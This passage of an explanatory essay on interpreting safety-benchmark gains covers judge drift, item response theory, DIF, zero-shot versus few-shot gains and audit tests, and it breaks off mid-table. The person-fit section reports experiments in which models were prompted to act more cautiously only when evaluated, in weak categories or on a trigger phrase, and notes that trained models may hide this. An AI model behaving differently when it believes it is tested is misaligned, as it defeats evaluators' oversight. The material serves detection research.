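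Severity also changed when providers replaced an older model with a newer one. In all five of Sunkavalli's same-provider comparisons, the average essay mark shifted by more than chance would explain, once by 133 points. A new version of a safety judge could likewise make a model seem to improve when its responses have not changed. We can't estimate the size of that effect from these figures, because marking essays requires finer distinctions than a pass or fail for safety.

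M's evaluator can avoid this problem by saving the responses from both tests and scoring them all with the same version of the judge. If the judge has to change, rescoring a fixed set of old responses will show whether its standard has changed. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100.

### Validate the judge before and after training

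The same judge's accuracy can change after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the responses it assesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five methods of attack, then compared them with the verdicts of four safety judges. The judges' accuracy varied with the model and the attack, and on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses it averaged only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

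These responses were unusually hard to judge because people labelled only those that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Judges are probably much more accurate on an ordinary benchmark run. The sample also left out any harmful responses that the earlier judge had missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, but this correction does not account for the missed responses either.

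To validate a judge for a score gain, people need to label responses from before and after training, including both passes and failures. They should not know which version of the model wrote a response or what the judge decided. With only 800 responses, they could label everything. On a larger benchmark, they could label random samples of passes and failures from each stage and scale up the results. Suppose they find the following for M:

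| | Judge's passes | Really safe among the passes | Judge's failures | Really safe among the failures | Really safe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 280 | 267 | 120 | 5 | 272 (68.0%) |
| After fine-tuning | 368 | 308 | 32 | 6 | 314 (78.5%) |

The real gain is 10.5 points, less than half the gain measured with the judge. The gap could arise if, for example, M learned to put an apology before a harmful answer. If the developer had validated the judge only before training, when 95% of its passes were correct, they would have used those error rates and estimated a gain of about 20 points.

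The evaluator should also break these results down by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that is accurate overall could therefore be inaccurate in the category where M seems to have improved.

### When refusal is the right target

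People can label responses consistently only if they know what counts as safe, and the two most common definitions can lead to different labels for the same response. Suppose a user asks how criminals clone bank cards, and the response explains the general idea and how to protect a card but gives no usable instructions. It fails if the benchmark requires a refusal, but passes if the benchmark requires only that the response do no harm.

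Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two definitions on models trained with general instructions, whose responses were less likely to be incoherent. The SORRY-Bench judge classified more responses as compliant than Llama Guard classified as harmful, which suggests that some responses complied with the request without being harmful. For the smallest model, harmfulness fell between the first and last passes through the training data, while compliance rose overall. A developer could have cited the harmfulness score to show that the model was becoming safer, or the compliance score to show that it was becoming less safe.

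The choice of prompts also mattered. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model seemed safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts, even though Llama Guard judged the responses to both.

The case for safe partial answers is strongest when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training models to make a strict choice between refusing and complying. The new reward penalised unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and otherwise rewarded helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. OpenAI reports that this made responses to such requests safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the models much more helpful. Part of the evidence is a comparison of two released models, GPT-5 and o3, which also differ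 in other ways. Still, a benchmark that counted only refusals as safe would have marked many of the responses this training aimed for as failures.

Refusal is the better target when any real help would be unacceptable, as with a nerve agent recipe, or when users could combine several partial answers into a dangerous one. Refusal is also easier to check: Gupta, Shah and Zhang used three judges to detect harm but only one to detect refusals, which they considered a more regular distinction. Partial answers can go wrong in less obvious ways. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, found that models sometimes gave abstract but still unsafe answers, or changed their behaviour after a minor rewording.

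An evaluator can use both definitions by deciding in advance which prompts require a refusal and which allow a safe partial answer. For the second group, the judge should rate harm and usefulness separately, so a model gets no credit for usefulness when it refuses or writes nonsense. The evaluator should also decide how to score clarifying questions, which many evaluations count as refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth point out.

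Writing the new definition into the judge's instructions may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they already tended to apply. Human labels can have the same problem. The labelling scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, even with significant caveats, but counts an incomplete answer that subtly redirects the user as harmless. Two careful people using this scale could label the answer about cloned bank cards differently.

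## Check whether the gain fits a change in one underlying trait

If fine-tuning strengthened M's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, M should improve across the whole benchmark, by an amount that depends on each item's difficulty. If M instead became familiar with some of the prompts, it would improve a lot on those items and only a little on others that are just as hard. An evaluator who has saved the results for each item can check which pattern they fit without writing new prompts.

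### What a rise in the trait predicts

Suppose every item has a discrimination of a = 1.5 and M's level of the trait, θ, rises from 0 to 1. Under the two-parameter model, the chance of passing an item of difficulty b = 0 rises from σ(0) = 50% to σ(1.5) = 82%. For an item with b = 2, it rises from 5% to 18%.

The table compares this case with one in which θ stays at 0 but M has become familiar with half the items at each difficulty, giving it an advantage of δ = 3 on those items. Gains are in percentage points.

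| Difficulty (b) | Chance of passing before | Gain on every item if θ rises to 1 | Gain on familiar items if only δ rises | Gain on other items if only δ rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 32 | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 14 | 45 | 0 |
| Average | 39% | 23 | 43 | 0 |

The total score barely distinguishes familiarity from a change in the trait, since familiarity raises it by 21 points and a rise in the trait (θ) raises it by 23. The item results do distinguish them, because a rise in θ cannot add 45 points on one item and nothing on another with the same difficulty and discrimination.

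A real rise in the trait helps most on items whose difficulty lies between its old and new levels. M already passes most of the easier items and still fails most of the harder ones, so a small gain on blunt requests is not suspicious. The relation between gain and difficulty is not enough by itself to show that the trait rose, because the gains on the familiar items are exactly those that a rise in θ from 0 to 2 would produce. Only the items that did not improve show that the gains came from familiarity.

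An item's gain also depends on its discrimination. If the item with b = 0 had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the same rise in θ would add 12 points instead of 32.

### The precedent of rising IQ scores

Psychologists have used the same reasoning to study IQ scores, which rose by about 3 points per decade over at least the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). If the tests are measurement invariant across generations, the gains reflect the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues checked this in five data sets in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004). Two data sets came from earlier studies and three were new, including Dutch results from 1967 and 1999 on an adult intelligence scale.

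They used multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which does for subtest scores roughly what item response theory does for passes and failures. It treats a person's expected score on a subtest as

expected score = τ + λη

where η is the person's level of the latent ability, λ is the subtest's loading (how strongly the score depends on that ability) and τ is the score expected when η is zero. If η rises by 0.5 between generations, a subtest with λ = 3 should gain 1.5 points. If it gains 4 points, τ must have risen by 2.5, and people in the later generation score higher than equally able people in the earlier one.

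Wicherts and colleagues concluded that invariance across generations was "untenable". They found a shift of this kind, called uniform bias, in some subtests but not all. Ability may therefore have risen as well, but the overall score gains cannot be used to measure how much it rose.

The same method can also support the conclusion that ability changed. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German students' scores on a test of reasoning with figures fell by about 5 IQ points per decade. Strict invariance held across all three groups, so the paper interprets the fall as a real change in ability. But the results might have looked much the same if later students had made less effort on every item.

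Retesting resembles fine-tuning more closely, because the same person takes the test twice. *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) examines whether the gains people make when they retake an IQ test or attend a training programme reflect g, or general ability. Psychologists infer g from the fact that people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. The paper's answer, given in its subtitle, is that the gains do not reflect g. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite it for the finding that retesting raises scores most on the subtests that depend least on g.

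If g alone had risen, the subtests with the highest g-loadings would have gained the most. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) combined 11 results covering 16,663 people and estimated a correlation of −0.38 between a subtest's g-loading and its gain between generations.

A negative correlation counts against the idea that g explains the whole gain, but it does not show that g stayed the same. In the following invented case, g rises by half a standard deviation, and practice also helps on the subtests that depend least on it:

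| g-loading | Gain from g | Gain from practice | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The correlation between g-loading and total gain is −1, even though g accounts for 68% of the improvement. An evaluator should therefore estimate how much each item gained beyond what the change in g predicts, rather than rely on a single correlation.

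Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, ran this check on the scores of 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999. For each subtest, they estimated how much of the gain a rise in general ability could not explain. Performance subtests, such as arranging blocks to match a pattern, gained more than their g-loadings predicted, and verbal subtests gained less.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Some call the Flynn effect "hollow" because people improved at particular tasks without becoming more intelligent. Others expect uneven gains because better living conditions let people specialise. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened, and *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* favours specialisation as the explanation. But Giangrande and colleagues point out that these correlations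 also depend on other features of the tests, so weaker correlations do not show what happened to the average level of g.

The same disagreement could arise over M. If its developer trained it mainly on fraud, its refusals of fraud might improve by more than a change in a single general trait would predict. The improvement could be real and useful to anyone worried about fraud, but it would not support a claim about harmful requests in general.

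### How to test individual items

Psychometricians find the items that depart from the prediction by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups on an item that remains after matching their members on the trait. A difference in overall pass rates is not DIF, because one group may have more of the trait.

The Mantel-Haenszel test is one of the simplest methods. The evaluator estimates every model's θ, sorts the models into bands with similar values and compares the groups within each band. In this invented example, developers X and Y have 60 models each, and the table shows how many pass one particular item:

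| Band | X's models that pass | Y's models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low θ | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Middle θ | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| High θ | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All models | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Overall, the developers appear equal on this item. But X has more models with high θ, so its models should pass more often, and Y leads by 20 points in every band. The test combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

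odds ratio = Σ(Y passes × X fails / N) / Σ(Y fails × X passes / N)

where N is the number of models in the band and Σ means a sum over the bands. Here the result is 7.65 / 2.65, or about 2.9. The odds that one of Y's models passes are nearly three times those for a model from X with a similar θ. Without DIF, the ratio would be close to 1.

Testing 400 items at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 20 by chance alone. To avoid this problem in their analysis of HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the groups, once matched, did not differ on any item. They recorded the largest test statistic in each set and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums. With this threshold, a benchmark without DIF has about a 5% chance of having any item flagged.

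### What the HarmBench flags mean

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. The test flagged 13 of the 398 items when they matched the models on a single score for the whole benchmark. It flagged only 1 when they scored direct requests, requests in a longer scenario and copyright prompts separately, and matched the models on the relevant score. A second method, which used each model's exact θ instead of grouping models into bands, flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with the separate scores.

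The most likely reason for the fall is that the single score combines different traits. Suppose one developer's model is good at withholding copyrighted text but poor at spotting danger in a long scenario, and another's is the reverse. The two models can have the same total score and still differ on the copyright items. Matching them on a copyright score instead removes that difference.

Separate scoring could also hide a real difference, because the scores used to match models come from the same items being tested. If one developer had trained its models on the copyright prompts, their copyright scores would rise, and the test would match them with models that scored equally high without that training. Familiarity with the prompts would then look like a higher level of the trait.

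The groups are also small. Anthropic's 11 models average fewer than four per band, so the test could easily miss moderate differences. Models from one developer share training methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would, which may have inflated the 13 flags. Stewart and colleagues therefore regard the fall from 13 flags to 1 as consistent with a mixture of traits but not as proof of it.

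They also compared models available only through their developers' services with models that anyone can download. The first group averaged 0.78 and the second 0.51, but no item was flagged under any scoring method. So even a very large gain in M's score need not produce DIF.

### Comparing M before and after training

To apply the method to fine-tuning, an evaluator can treat M before training and M after training as the two groups, but each group then contains only one model. Fitting a two-parameter model to M's results alone would mean estimating 800 item parameters and two values of θ from 800 passes and failures. If M failed an item before training and passed it afterwards, the evaluator cannot tell from these data whether M's trait rose or M had seen the prompt.

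The item parameters therefore have to come from a wider pool of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to 192 models, and the estimates were still unstable. When they fitted two random halves of the models separately, the 25 HarmBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 38% of it in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%.

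The pool should exclude both versions of M and, as far as possible, other models trained on the benchmark's prompts. If many models in the pool had been trained on a prompt, it would appear easy, and the effect of M's own training on it would look normal.

Next, the evaluator should sort the items by how closely they resemble the fine-tuning data, before looking at M's results. Sorting them afterwards would make it too easy to find a category that happened to improve. Research on IQ tests gives some reason to think such advance predictions can work. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* found that a theory of how people solve test problems could predict which items in a fairly uniform test would show the largest gains between generations.

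Suppose that 200 of M's 400 prompts closely resemble its training data and the other 200 do not, and that the pool gives both halves the same mix of difficulty and discrimination. M's results might be as follows:

| | Passes before | Passes after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dissimilar prompts | 140 | 174 | 34 |
| 200 similar prompts | 140 | 194 | 54 |
| All prompts | 280 | 368 | 88 |

The dissimilar prompts are the anchor items, which are used to estimate θ. If the trait explains the whole gain, M should pass about 174 of the similar prompts. It passes 194. The standard error of this difference, allowing for chance in both halves, is about 7 passes, so the excess of 20 is probably not luck. A rise in the trait would then account for 68 of the 88 additional passes, or 17 of the 22 points gained.

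Estimating θ from all 400 prompts would understate the excess on the similar prompts. Those prompts would raise the estimate, so the predicted number of passes would be about 184 in each half, and the excess would appear to be only 10.

Even the 17 points are uncertain, because training may have given M some advantage on the anchor items too. Some of the excess may also be a real improvement. Repeating the fine-tuning with many seeds would provide enough models for a proper Mantel-Haenszel test, although models fine-tuned from the same starting model are less informative than unrelated ones.

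Another way to look for familiarity with a benchmark is to check whether a model reproduces its errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted an item response model to 114 models' answers on seven benchmarks. They looked for items on which more capable models were less likely to choose the official answer, a sign that the answer was wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the apparent errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developer may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or optimised it for them in some other way. Land and Bikel say they cannot tell which from the responses alone.

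A refusal benchmark might wrongly include a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count only a refusal as a pass. A model that got better at recognising harm should start to answer this question, and so fail the item. If a model starts to pass such items after fine-tuning, it has probably learned the benchmark's prompts or become more likely to refuse in general.

### Does the pattern of responses fit the model?

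Person-fit statistics suit an evaluator who has only M, because they are computed for one model across many items, whereas DIF concerns one item across many models. They measure how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated θ. In human testing, an improbable pattern can be a sign of cheating or careless answering.

The four items from the start of this section have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2. A model that passes any two of them has an estimated θ of 0.5. A model with that θ has a 38% chance of passing the two easiest items and failing the two hardest, and about a 0.1% chance of doing the reverse, although the total score is the same.

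The statistic l_z puts this comparison on a standard scale:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Here l is the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed pattern, and the expected value and standard deviation are those of l for models with the same θ. The ordinary pattern has an l_z of about 0.9, and the reversed one has an l_z of about −4.8.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect deliberate changes in behaviour. They gave models 196 direct requests from HarmBench, with a system prompt telling the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction covered every request. In others, it covered only the category of harm on which the model was weakest, or only requests that contained a trigger phrase. They worded the instruction plainly, as a persona, or with an incentive.

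They flagged a run if its l_z was below −0.87, a threshold that 10% of ordinary models also fall below. The table shows the percentage of runs flagged, each based on 10 or 11 runs:

| Where the model was more cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 91% | 100% | 80% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Every item | 18% | 20% | 70% |

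The statistic detected most selective changes but missed most uniform ones under the plain and persona wordings. Greater caution on every item looks much like a higher θ, so the pattern of passes remains plausible.

A flag is also weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. The statistic flags 10% of ordinary models, so if 1 gain in 10 were selective and it caught 90% of those, half of all flags would be false alarms. The evaluator should calculate l_z for M both before and after training, because a sharp fall is more informative than one low value, which could mean only that M has always been an unusual model.

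The experiment changed the models' behaviour with prompts, not training. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to hide their behaviour may be harder to catch. Ordinary fine-tuning could also leave a fainter pattern than an instruction to be cautious in one category, so the detection rates for selective changes may not apply to M.

An ability-shift test, meant to catch the uniform changes, compared each model's θ on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together flagged 94–97% of runs of every type. The ability-shift test is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently from before, but M's developer already knows that M's score has changed and wants to know why.

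A shift in θ explains little about why a model scores higher. In the uniform runs, estimated θ rose by a median of 1.69 without any training, after the models were only told to be careful because someone was testing them. A rise of that size is enough to raise the chance of passing an item with a = 1 and b = 0 from 50% to 84%. If fine-tuning taught M to be careful whenever it recognised a test, its item gains could match the prediction and its l_z could remain normal.

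The check would also miss a model that refuses every request, because the two-parameter model predicts a pass on every item when θ is very high.

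## Compare zero-shot and few-shot gains

Adding an instruction to be careful or a few solved examples to the prompt can raise a model's refusal score without any training. If examples alone would have produced part of M's improvement in the original version, that part may reflect little more than learning which answers score well on the benchmark. An evaluator can check this by measuring M's gain over the original version both with and without examples.

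### What solved examples add to a score

Few-shot examples show a model the answer format. If a benchmark accepts only "safe" or "unsafe", a model that writes a paragraph will fail, and one example may be enough to prevent that. The examples also show whether the task is to judge a request or respond to it. Any refusals in them reveal the desired stance.

Few-shot examples can have a large effect on a safety score. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a prompt of 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. TruthfulQA scores rose much more when the prompt contained examples from TruthfulQA instead of these conversations. They took this as a sign that the problem TruthfulQA exposes is not a difficult alignment problem.

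Fine-tuning can teach a model the same things. Askell and colleagues did this deliberately with a method they called context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The training minimises

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. On many of their tests, the distilled model did about as well without the prompt as the original did with it. A developer who tested both versions without the prompt would have recorded a gain, even though the original could already behave that way when prompted.

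They also compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. Distillation did better on their test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but most of its advantage disappeared when both models received a short prompt.

In the equation P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b) + δ), a model that doesn't know the format has a negative δ. Examples bring δ closer to zero for such a model and do little for one that already knows the format. But examples of refusals may also push δ above zero. Suppose the original M passes 70% of the prompts with no examples, 72% after examples of harmless questions with helpful answers, and 78% after a mixture of these and refused harmful requests. The format then accounts for about 2 points and the demonstrated refusals for about 6. The evaluator should also run harmless requests with the same examples to check whether the refusals make M refuse everything.

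### M's two gains

With the mixed examples, M's results are as follows:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| Few-shot | 78% | 90% | 12 points |
| Effect of the examples | +8 points | −2 points | |

The zero-shot gain is 10 points larger than the few-shot gain. This difference always equals the change in the effect of the examples, here 8 − (−2) = 10. Before fine-tuning, the examples raised M's score by 8 points. Afterwards they no longer helped, and the 2-point drop could be due to chance.

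The obvious interpretation is that about 10 of the 22 points came from what the examples could already supply, and about 12 came from something else. Both numbers are uncertain. If each gain has a standard error of 2.3 points and the errors are independent, the 10-point difference between the gains has a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points, and a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points. Comparing the two gains prompt by prompt would give a better estimate.

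The 10 points may still matter for safety, because users seldom put examples of refusals before their requests. A model that refuses only after seeing such examples is less safe in use than one that doesn't need them. Leaked test items or a greater tendency to refuse everything could raise the score in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the other 12 points reflect a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests in particular.

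### What each pattern supports

| Zero-shot | Few-shot | What the pattern supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Similar gain | The improvement does not depend on learning the format or task | Whether M learned these particular prompts or refuses too much |
| Gain | No change | Fine-tuning did the work of the examples | How much users benefit, since they rarely supply examples |
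| No change | Gain | M makes better use of examples | Whether M is any safer without them |
| Gain | Loss | M handles bare requests better, but examples now disrupt its refusals | Whether other long prompts disrupt them too |
| Loss | Gain | M depends more on examples than before | Whether M lost the format or its tendency to refuse |
| Gain | Near the ceiling from the start | Only that M improved without examples | Whether M would also improve on harder prompts with examples |

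The last case can look like a gain that depends on the prompt. Suppose M's few-shot score had risen from 90% to 98%. The few-shot gain would be 14 points smaller than the zero-shot gain, but both would be about 1.6 or 1.7 in log-odds, so the ceiling could explain the whole difference. M's actual few-shot gain is only 0.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.6 zero-shot, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain the difference.

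### Prompt format as a source of variance

A different set of examples might have given M a few-shot gain of 6 points or 18. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed, treats choices like this as samples from a larger set of possible choices and estimates how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores.

Suppose the developer tests several fine-tuned versions of M on the same 400 prompts in various formats. The table gives invented variances, in squared percentage points, for a score from one format and for an average over four:

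| Source of variance | One format | Four formats |
|---|---|---|
| Version (real differences in average score) | 16 | 16 |
| Format (shifts every version equally) | 8 | 2 |
| Version × format (helps some versions more than others) | 12 | 3 |
| Randomness in the responses | 2 | 0.5 |

M's 10-point difference between gains is an example of a version × format effect.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, a 2026 study, uses the theory's two standard coefficients. The relative coefficient applies to comparisons between versions tested in the same formats:

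relative coefficient = version / (version + version × format + randomness)

The absolute coefficient applies to a score reported on its own, such as 92%, and adds the format variance to the denominator. With one format, the relative coefficient is 16/30, or 0.53, and the absolute one is 16/38, or 0.42. Averaging over four formats raises them to 0.82 and 0.74. If the developer instead keeps one format and collects four responses to each prompt, the relative coefficient rises only to 0.56.

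Another ratio, adapted from *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), divides the version × format variance by the sum of that variance and the version variance. Here it is 12/28, or 0.43. A value near 1 would mean that scores reflect the pairing of model and format more than the model itself.

Published estimates of the effect of prompts vary widely. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in a measure based on a probe, which reads a model's internal activity. Using unlimited items would raise the relative coefficient from 0.018 to just 0.021, but using unlimited prompt wrappers (the text placed around each item) would raise it to 0.541. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) argues that its three prompt styles contributed little variance compared with other sources.

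The choice of benchmark may affect safety scores more than the surrounding format does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four benchmarks, with four scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model). The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance. The generalisability coefficient was 0.25 (95% interval 0 to 0.88), so five models were too few to tell whether the scores were reliable.

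Evaluators should also avoid counting related formats as independent. The 36 wrappers in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* combined six versions of one part with six of another. Treating them as independent would have given a coefficient of 0.63 instead of 0.26. For M, ten sets of examples drawn from the same small pool would provide less evidence than ten unrelated sets. Zero-shot testing is a distinct condition, so evaluators should report its results separately instead of averaging them with the few-shot results.

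### Alignment tax and alignment bonus

Researchers have long asked whether making a model safer reduces its ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues looked for this loss by testing models with and without their prompt of 14 conversations, and after context distillation. The conversations did not contain solved examples of the test tasks, so the tests did not compare zero-shot and few-shot scores. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and distillation both lowered scores slightly at every model size. But changing the format of the Lambada passages affected scores far more than the prompt did.

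In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared zero-shot and few-shot performance. They trained models of various sizes with a reward based on human preferences and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The smaller models' average scores fell. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved zero-shot, which Bai and colleagues called an alignment bonus, but their few-shot performance stayed the same.

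A likely explanation is that training taught the larger models to answer without examples but added little knowledge. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that a gain in programming came from better instruction following. Their comparison covered general ability, so it does not show how gains in refusals would differ between zero-shot and few-shot tests.

More recent studies report a "safety tax", a trade-off between safety and reasoning, in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.2 points in DeepSeek-32B and 14.6 points in LIMO. Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset that a larger DeepSeek model helped produce, reduced harmful responses less in DeepSeek-32B than in other models. *Safety Tax* interprets this as the same trade-off.

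Whether safety training must reduce general performance is less clear. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance, which doesn't match the results for the larger models in Bai and colleagues' experiment. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a more neutral definition, counting a tax only if reasoning performance is lower after safety training than before. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. It also describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

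The result of this subtraction still depends on the prompt. After training on short refusals, a model might stop writing out its reasoning, or put its answer somewhere the scorer doesn't check. If adding a few examples to the prompt restores the lost accuracy, the ability probably survived; otherwise, lasting damage is more likely. M's evaluator should run the tests of general ability both zero-shot and few-shot too.

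### Training on the test task

A few examples may not be enough to make a comparison between two models fair. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test's tasks during training. Developers might, for instance, add question-and-answer templates to the training data or choose the data that most improve benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from training on the test questions.

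One study compared 56 base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned. With the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. These differences appeared even though every test prompt contained five solved examples.

They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

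Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the correction by giving task training to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the untrained originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received further task training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. The correction can therefore remove an advantage known to come from task training.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned a format rather than particular answers. When the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, the older and newer models differed by at most about a point on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the questions, this would probably have helped them in both formats.

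*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the correction to 61 models on 24 benchmarks, all zero-shot. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the benchmarks' model rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared base models with fine-tuned versions of the same models, which is closer to M's case. Their correction trains each model by reinforcement learning, first on one labelled example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding responses that match the model's own majority answer. Before the correction, versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that others had fine-tuned for mathematics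 outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, this lead almost disappeared, although the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept an advantage.

The uncorrected scores came from earlier papers, so differences in test settings may explain part of the change. One Llama base model's score on a mathematics test rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the fine-tuned version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The 0.6% was probably a poor measure of the base model's mathematical ability, but the corrective training may also have improved that ability.

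The main objection to the method is that equal training can also narrow a real difference in ability. If one pupil has learned algebra and another hasn't, teaching algebra to both will narrow the gap between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that equal training removes an advantage in preparation, but this does not prove that it leaves every real difference intact.

The objection is stronger for safety. The obvious training data for a refusal benchmark are harmful requests paired with refusals, which M's developer used for the safety fine-tuning. Training the original M on the same data would repeat that fine-tuning and erase the gain whatever its cause. Wang and Heckel's majority reward would not work either, because the original M already refuses most of the benchmark's prompts and the reward would encourage it to refuse all of them. They saw a similar collapse on a medical test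 when they omitted the labelled example, and the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

M's evaluator could instead train both versions on harmless conversations that use the benchmark's format and contain no refusals. If the original version then rose from 70% to 75% and the fine-tuned version stayed at 92%, unfamiliarity with the format would plausibly explain 5 of the 22 points. The training could also weaken refusals, as ordinary fine-tuning did in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, so a fall in either score would be hard to interpret.

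Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable, and evaluators may struggle to correct for training on a developer's private data. The corrected score also measures a model that nobody plans to release. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the method to judge what a model could do after adaptation, and testing the model as it is to judge whether it is ready to use. M's developer should therefore base a release decision on the version users will get, and use the corrected scores only to work out what fine-tuning changed.

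## Measure again with questions the training could not target

All the comparisons so far use the same 400 benchmark prompts. If M learned how to respond to those prompts specifically, much of its gain could survive any change to the examples or format around them. An evaluator can check for this by testing both versions of M on new prompts that the developer could not have used in training but that measure the same construct. This kind of second test is called an audit test. Researchers developed the method to find out whether rising scores in American schools meant that pupils were learning more.

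### Score inflation in schools

A school test contains a few dozen questions from a subject with thousands of facts and skills. The score is informative because pupils who do well on those questions usually know much of the rest of the subject. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing at Harvard, calls scores inflated when they rise by more than pupils' mastery of the whole subject.

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) lists seven ways teachers prepare pupils for a high-stakes test. The first row of the table combines three of them, and the middle column gives rough counterparts in safety fine-tuning.

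| What teachers do | Counterpart in fine-tuning | Effect on pupils' mastery |
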